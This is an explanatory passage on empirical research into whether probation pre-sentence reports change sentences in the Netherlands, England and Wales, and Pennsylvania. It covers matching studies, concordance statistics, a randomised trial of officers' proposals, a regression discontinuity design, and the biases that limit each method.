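Since 2004, Dutch probation officers have based their reports on a risk-needs assessment called RISc, derived from the English tool OASys. The report rates the defendant's overall risk as low, medium or high and describes the problems behind it. Because the probation service introduced RISc gradually, many defendants went to trial without such a report. The service assessed some of them with RISc afterwards, to plan their time in prison or their supervision. For *Pre-sentence reports and punishment*, van Wingerden, van Wilsem and Moerings (2014)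 therefore had the same detailed information about people sentenced with and without a risk-based report.

From 30,565 cases in 2005 to 2007, the researchers kept 16,318 people assessed before trial and 4,920 assessed only afterwards. The second group had committed more serious offences and had more previous convictions, so a simple comparison would have favoured the reports. The researchers matched the two groups in three steps:

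1. They used the recorded facts to estimate each person's probability of having a report, known as a propensity score.
2. For each person without a report, they looked for someone with a report whose probability differed by no more than 0.05.
3. They accepted the pair only if both people were also alike on nine facts: type of offence, whether it was attempted or completed, sex, age group, country of birth, type of criminal record, detention before trial, presence in court and RISc risk level.

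This produced 3,059 pairs. The two groups then differed significantly on only one of the characteristics that the researchers checked, problems with housing.

| Sentence (with a report / without) | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | 42% / 49% | 62% / 66% | 82% / 85% |
| Suspended sentence with special conditions | 41% / 75% | 54% / 70% | 45% / 61% |
| Only a suspended sentence, with no special conditions | 16% / 5% | 8% / 2% | 3% / 0% |
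| Community service | 57% / 52% | 39% / 36% | 16% / 16% |
| Median prison term of those imprisoned | 180 / 300 days | 180 / 300 days | 180 / 180 days |

(One person can receive several of these sentences, so the percentages do not add up to 100.)

Van Wingerden and colleagues had expected reports to lead to lighter sentences for low-risk people and heavier ones for high-risk people. Low-risk people with a report did get lighter sentences. But high-risk people with a report were no more likely to be in detention than those without one, and they were less likely to have special conditions. The small differences in detention and prison terms for the high-risk group could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that judges treated the personal circumstances in the report as reasons for leniency, which judges cannot do when they know little about the defendant.

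### What matching could not remove

The main weakness of the Dutch study is how people got into the group without reports. The probation service assessed them after trial partly because of the sentence they had received. Someone with special conditions needed supervision, and someone with at least three or four months left in prison needed a plan for release. A person with a suspended sentence and no conditions needed neither, so they would rarely appear in the data.

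Suppose judges sentence 100 people without reports and give 40 of them special conditions. The probation service later assesses all 40, but only 20 of the other 60. If the data include only people who were assessed, 40 of the 60 people without a report, or 67 per cent, will have special conditions. If judges give special conditions to 40 per cent of similar people with reports, reports will seem to have cut the rate from 67 to 40 per cent even though they had no effect.

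The largest differences in the Dutch table are in its second and third rows, where this problem would produce them. The researchers recognized part of the problem and excluded everyone who had received only a fine, because people in the comparison group could not have had that outcome. The same reasoning applies, though less strictly, to other light sentences.

The prison terms have a similar flaw. People with only a few weeks left to serve would not have been assessed in prison, so short terms are probably missing from the group without reports, which makes its typical term look longer. That group's detention rate could be too low or too high, because missing short-term prisoners would lower it and missing people with light sentences would raise it. The overall difference in detention, 61 per cent with a report and 66 per cent without, is therefore the most useful result, but it is small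 enough for either bias to matter.

Matching can also account only for recorded facts. Van Wingerden and colleagues could not match on the quality of the defence lawyer or the number of earlier violent offences, though they saw no reason why these should differ between the groups. The timing of the assessment may matter too. RISc covers housing and work, and a man assessed in prison may have lost both because of his sentence, which could put him in a higher risk group than he belonged to at trial.

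Some people in the comparison group had an older kind of report, written without RISc, and the researchers could not reliably identify those people. If the older reports also led to more lenient sentences, the study would underestimate the difference between a report and no report. The study also cannot separate the effect of the officer's account from that of the risk level, since the judge received both in the same document.

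### How often English courts follow the proposal

In England and Wales most research on influence has used concordance, the share of cases in which the court passes the sentence that the report proposed. Freund and Wolcke give the figures for April 2024 to March 2025. (A discharge is a conviction without immediate punishment.)

| Sentence proposed | Passed: immediate prison | Passed: suspended prison sentence | Passed: community order | Passed: fine | Passed: discharge |
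|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate prison | **88%** | 9% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Community order | 15% | 35% | **47%** | 1% | 0% |
| Fine | 2% | 17% | 17% | **56%** | 5% |
| Discharge | 1% | 10% | 16% | 25% | **46%** |

Community sentences made up 89 per cent of the proposals and immediate prison 9 per cent (Ministry of Justice, 2025), so courts followed about half of all proposals. The rates barely changed in the year to March 2026, when courts followed 87 per cent of proposals for prison and 46 per cent of those for community sentences, according to the Ministry of Justice.

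The figure for community orders makes courts look more resistant than they were, because officers no longer propose suspended sentences. They proposed 12,762 in 2018 but, after new guidance that year, only three in the year to March 2025. A suspended sentence now counts as a disagreement even if it carries the same drug treatment and unpaid work the officer proposed for a community order. Courts usually agreed with officers on what matters most to the defendant, which is whether they go straight to prison. Only 15 per cent of the people for whom officers proposed a community order did.

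### Why agreement is not influence

Concordance between proposals and sentences can be high even when reports have no influence. If an officer knows the local judge well and always proposes the sentence the judge would have passed anyway, concordance is 100 per cent but the reports have changed nothing. Another officer might propose community orders for 100 people the judge was going to imprison, and persuade the judge in 30 cases. Concordance would be only 30 per cent, but 30 people would have avoided prison.

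Officers have good reasons to recommend the sentence they expect the judge to want. A judge told researchers in Scotland that an "unrealistic suggestion" reduces the value of the whole report. Tata (2019), in *Selling 'Alternatives to Prison' to Judicial Consumers*, quotes a 1967 remark that officers make recommendations "anticipating the recommendation the court desires to receive". Officers and judges also read the same criminal record and guidelines, so they would often agree even if neither knew the other's view.

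This explains much of the 88 per cent agreement on prison. English officers may recommend immediate prison only in clear cases, where the judge would probably have chosen it without a report. Robinson and Wolcke also pass on a warning that high agreement on severe sentences may mean that reports have persuaded courts to punish too harshly.

Low concordance is just as hard to interpret. A judge who had planned a year in prison may suspend the sentence after learning from the report that the defendant cares for a disabled mother. If the report proposed a community order, the official statistics count the case as a disagreement, even though the report kept the defendant out of prison.

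To measure a report's influence, a researcher needs to know what sentence the judge would have imposed without it. Judges could write down a provisional sentence before opening the report, and the researcher could count how many sentences changed and in which direction. These notes would be better evidence than the recollections of Pennsylvania judges who said that reports rarely changed their minds. But a judge who ordered the report because they were unsure what to impose has no provisional sentence to record, and a judge who has written one down may be reluctant to change it.

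### Whether better reports have more effect

If reports influence judges, good ones should influence them more than bad ones. Downing and Lynch (1997) tested this in *Pre-Sentence Reports: Does Quality Matter?*, using reports from a busy magistrates' court in the south-west of England. They found little or no relationship between a report's quality and whether the court followed its proposal. There was some relationship for reports that proposed community sentences, but it was not statistically significant. The officers supported checks on quality but had no common definition of it.

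Gelsthorpe and Raynor's study from the early 1990s had a different result. According to Robinson and Wolcke, they found that when reports were better, courts relied less on prison and passed community orders with more confidence. Judges and magistrates who looked at a sample of the reports rated them much as the researchers had.

The two findings are compatible, because one concerns agreement with the officer's proposal and the other concerns the use of prison. Courts may disagree more often with a careful officer, who sometimes proposes a sentence they did not expect, than with a careless one, who can get high agreement by always proposing the usual sentence. Neither finding shows cause and effect. Officers may write better reports on people who talk openly in the interview and have a job and a home to describe, and courts would be less likely to imprison those people anyway.

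### Tata's case against relying on reports

Governments in Scotland, and in England and Wales, have long hoped that reports would reduce imprisonment for less serious crimes. In *Reducing Prison Sentencing Through Pre-Sentence Reports* (2018), the legal scholar Cyrus Tata argues that decades of this policy have produced no significant reduction. He says this is because governments did not want to challenge the idea that the sentence belongs to the judge alone, so they left officers to "sell" judges alternatives to prison one case at a time.

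On this account, the officer must show that treatment or unpaid work is credible, but nobody has to show that prison is. Calling prison a last resort therefore makes it the default, because it is what remains when the judge finds the alternative unconvincing. Tata also thinks that judges can never be satisfied. They complain that full reports are long-winded and that short ones have "too many ticky boxes". Governments respond with new formats and newly named community sentences, which judges also come to distrust. The officer is supposed to propose a realistic sentence, but judges differ, and there is little openly available information about sentences in similar cases.

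The evidence for the failure is a national trend in prison numbers, which depend on how many serious cases reach court and how long the sentences are. The numbers might have risen further without reports. In England and Wales, the number of reports also fell from 211,494 in 2010 to 103,004 in 2019, so the later part of the period is a poor test of what reports can do.

The claim that judges are perpetually dissatisfied with reports is also open to doubt. Robinson and Wolcke describe Magistrates' Association surveys from 2015 and 2016 in which magistrates were broadly satisfied with reports, although the samples were not representative. Tata's point about the default is stronger, because it limits how far reports can persuade judges, however well they are written. A judge who starts from prison and waits for a reason to depart from it will imprison more people than one who starts from a community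 order, even if both read the same reports. Tata proposes that judges lead a team that includes probation officers but keep the final decision.

### Whether people with reports complete their sentences

A report could be useful without making the sentence lighter if it helped the court choose conditions the defendant can keep. Gray, Finn and colleagues (2023) studied this for the Ministry of Justice in *The impact of oral and fast delivery pre-sentence reports*. They followed about 91,000 community orders and suspended sentences in England and Wales from their start in 2016 until they ended. They counted an order as successful if it ran its full course or ended early for good progress, and as failed if it ended early because of a new conviction or a breach of its conditions.

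The researchers compared each case with a report to several without one, giving more weight to the closest matches. They matched on more than 20 characteristics, including age, sex, ethnicity, offence, region, a reoffending score and the conditions of the sentence. They left out standard reports, which were few and covered more complex cases.

| How the order ended | Fast report | Similar people, no report | Oral report | Similar people, no report |
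|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successfully | 80% | 73% | 73% | 68% |
| Early, after a new conviction | 11% | 15% | 15% | 17% |
| Early, after a breach | 9% | 12% | 13% | 15% |

The figures do not show that fast reports work better than oral ones, because the two kinds went to different people and each had its own comparison group.

Gray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of motivation or of the complexity of people's problems. This is a serious gap because a report normally requires an interview. Defendants who attend the interview have already kept one appointment with the probation service and are probably more likely to keep later ones. Some of the difference may reflect how reliable they were before anyone wrote a report.

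The study also includes only people who received a community order or suspended sentence. If an officer reports that a man has no intention of complying and the judge sends him to prison, he drops out of the figures, and the completion rate among people with reports rises although nobody has done better. If a report instead persuades a judge to give a community order to a man with a bad record who would otherwise have gone to prison, he joins the figures and may lower the rate.

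The researchers repeated the matching without the conditions of the sentence, using only facts available beforehand, and got nearly the same result. If reports worked mainly by leading courts to impose different types or numbers of conditions, the difference should have shrunk when the researchers matched on those conditions. Any real benefit therefore probably had another source, such as a better fit between the person and a particular programme, or a supervisor who knew more at the start.

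The researchers call their results initial evidence, not definitive, but still recommend that courts request more reports. A gain of five or seven percentage points would be worth having if the reports caused it. However, the study does not examine whether reports changed the sentences, and someone who completes an order may still get into trouble after it ends.

### A randomised trial of officers' proposals

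Random assignment removes selection bias, but few researchers would deny reports to a random half of defendants, since some might go to prison for lack of one. Barnett and Fitzalan Howard (2023), in *An evaluation of a brief intervention to protect good decision-making*, avoided this problem by randomising the officers. Their trial, part of the government's pilot in magistrates' courts, tested a way to reduce bias against ethnic minorities in same-day reports.

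The trial involved 108 report writers at 14 courts, who produced 985 reports in ten months. One group worked as usual. Writers in the other group had to think of a feasible alternative to the first sentence that came to mind, make the best case for it, and then choose between the two. This was meant to interrupt the habit of proposing the same few sentences under time pressure. The exercise took seven minutes on average.

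A quarter of the officers assigned to the exercise never completed it for any report, and only 58.5 per cent of the reports in that group followed it fully. Experienced officers told the researchers that it was unnecessary and hard to fit in, while the three newer officers interviewed found it useful.

Across the trial, white defendants were more likely than ethnic minority defendants to get a proposal that leaned towards rehabilitation, even after the researchers allowed for other differences. The exercise made this worse, because officers assigned to it were more likely to propose a mainly punitive sentence for ethnic minority defendants. It did not change how burdensome the proposals were overall.

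The effect was strongest among officers who had not done the exercise properly. Barnett and Fitzalan Howard suggest that some officers resented the instruction and that it may have made them more conscious of the defendant's ethnicity. Or the officers who ignored it may have been more biased to begin with. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because officers were randomly assigned to the exercise but chose whether to do it, so comparing those who did it with those who didn't introduces selection bias.

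The trial measured only the officers' proposals, so it does not show whether judges followed the harsher ones. It does show that researchers can run an experiment on reports in busy courts. To test the reports themselves, researchers could let judges order them as usual, then add reports in a random selection of the cases where the judge had not ordered one. Nobody would lose a report, and comparing sentences in the selected cases with those in the other cases where no report was ordered would measure the effect of the extra reports.

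### A test at Pennsylvania's cut-offs

Pennsylvania's instrument creates something close to a random experiment. People with 4 and 5 points are much alike, but only those with 4 get the notation. Similarly, of people with 11 and 12 points, only those with 12 get it. If the notation leads to more reports, a researcher can compare sentences on either side of each cutoff to estimate the effect of the extra reports. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

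The estimate is a simple division:

Effect of a report = difference in sentences at the cut-off ÷ difference in the share of people with a report

Suppose 50 per cent of people who score 4 have a report and 18 per cent go to prison, while 30 per cent of people who score 5 have a report and 20 per cent go to prison. The notation has raised the share with a report by 20 percentage points and lowered the share in prison by 2. Dividing −2 by 20 gives −0.1, so each extra report reduced the chance of prison by 10 percentage points on average. The result applies only to people near the cut-off whose judges ordered a report because of the notation.

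Two problems could bias the estimate. First, people with 4 points differ slightly from people with 5, so their sentences would differ somewhat even without the notation. A researcher would have to use the other scores to work out how much imprisonment normally changes with each point, but there are only five scores below the lower line, and the seven above the upper line cover only about 4 per cent of people. Second, the estimate assumes that the notation affects sentences only through reports. A judge who guesses that it means low risk might be lenient without ordering a report. In Virginia, the form openly recommended an alternative sentence, so the same kind of comparison measured the effect of the recommendation, not of a report.

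The greatest difficulty is that the method depends on judges responding to the notation. The table shows how much the share of people in prison would change at the cut-off, in percentage points, under different assumptions:

| True effect of a report on the chance of prison | Notation adds 20 points to the share with a report | Notation adds 1 point | Notation adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 10 points | −2 | −0.1 | 0 |
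| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises it by 10 points | +2 | +0.1 | 0 |

In the last column, the jump in sentences at the cut-off is always zero, even if reports save many people from prison or send many there, because equal shares of people on both sides have a report. The Commission's early analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports, which suggests that Pennsylvania is in that column or close to it. A researcher who found no jump in sentences there would learn that the notation has no effect, but not whether reports change sentences.

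More data would not help much. If about 20 per cent of people near the line go to prison, a study needs roughly 6,000 people on each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 2 percentage points. To detect a change of 0.1 points, it needs about 2.5 million on each side, far more than Pennsylvania could supply.

The test would work if the score directly triggered the report, as the Pennsylvania Bar Association proposed in 2019. If every flagged defendant had a report and 30 per cent of the others did, the share with reports would differ by 70 percentage points at the line. If each report changed the chance of prison by 10 points, the share in prison would then differ by 7 points. Detecting that would take about 500 people on each side, before any allowance for the trend between scores.
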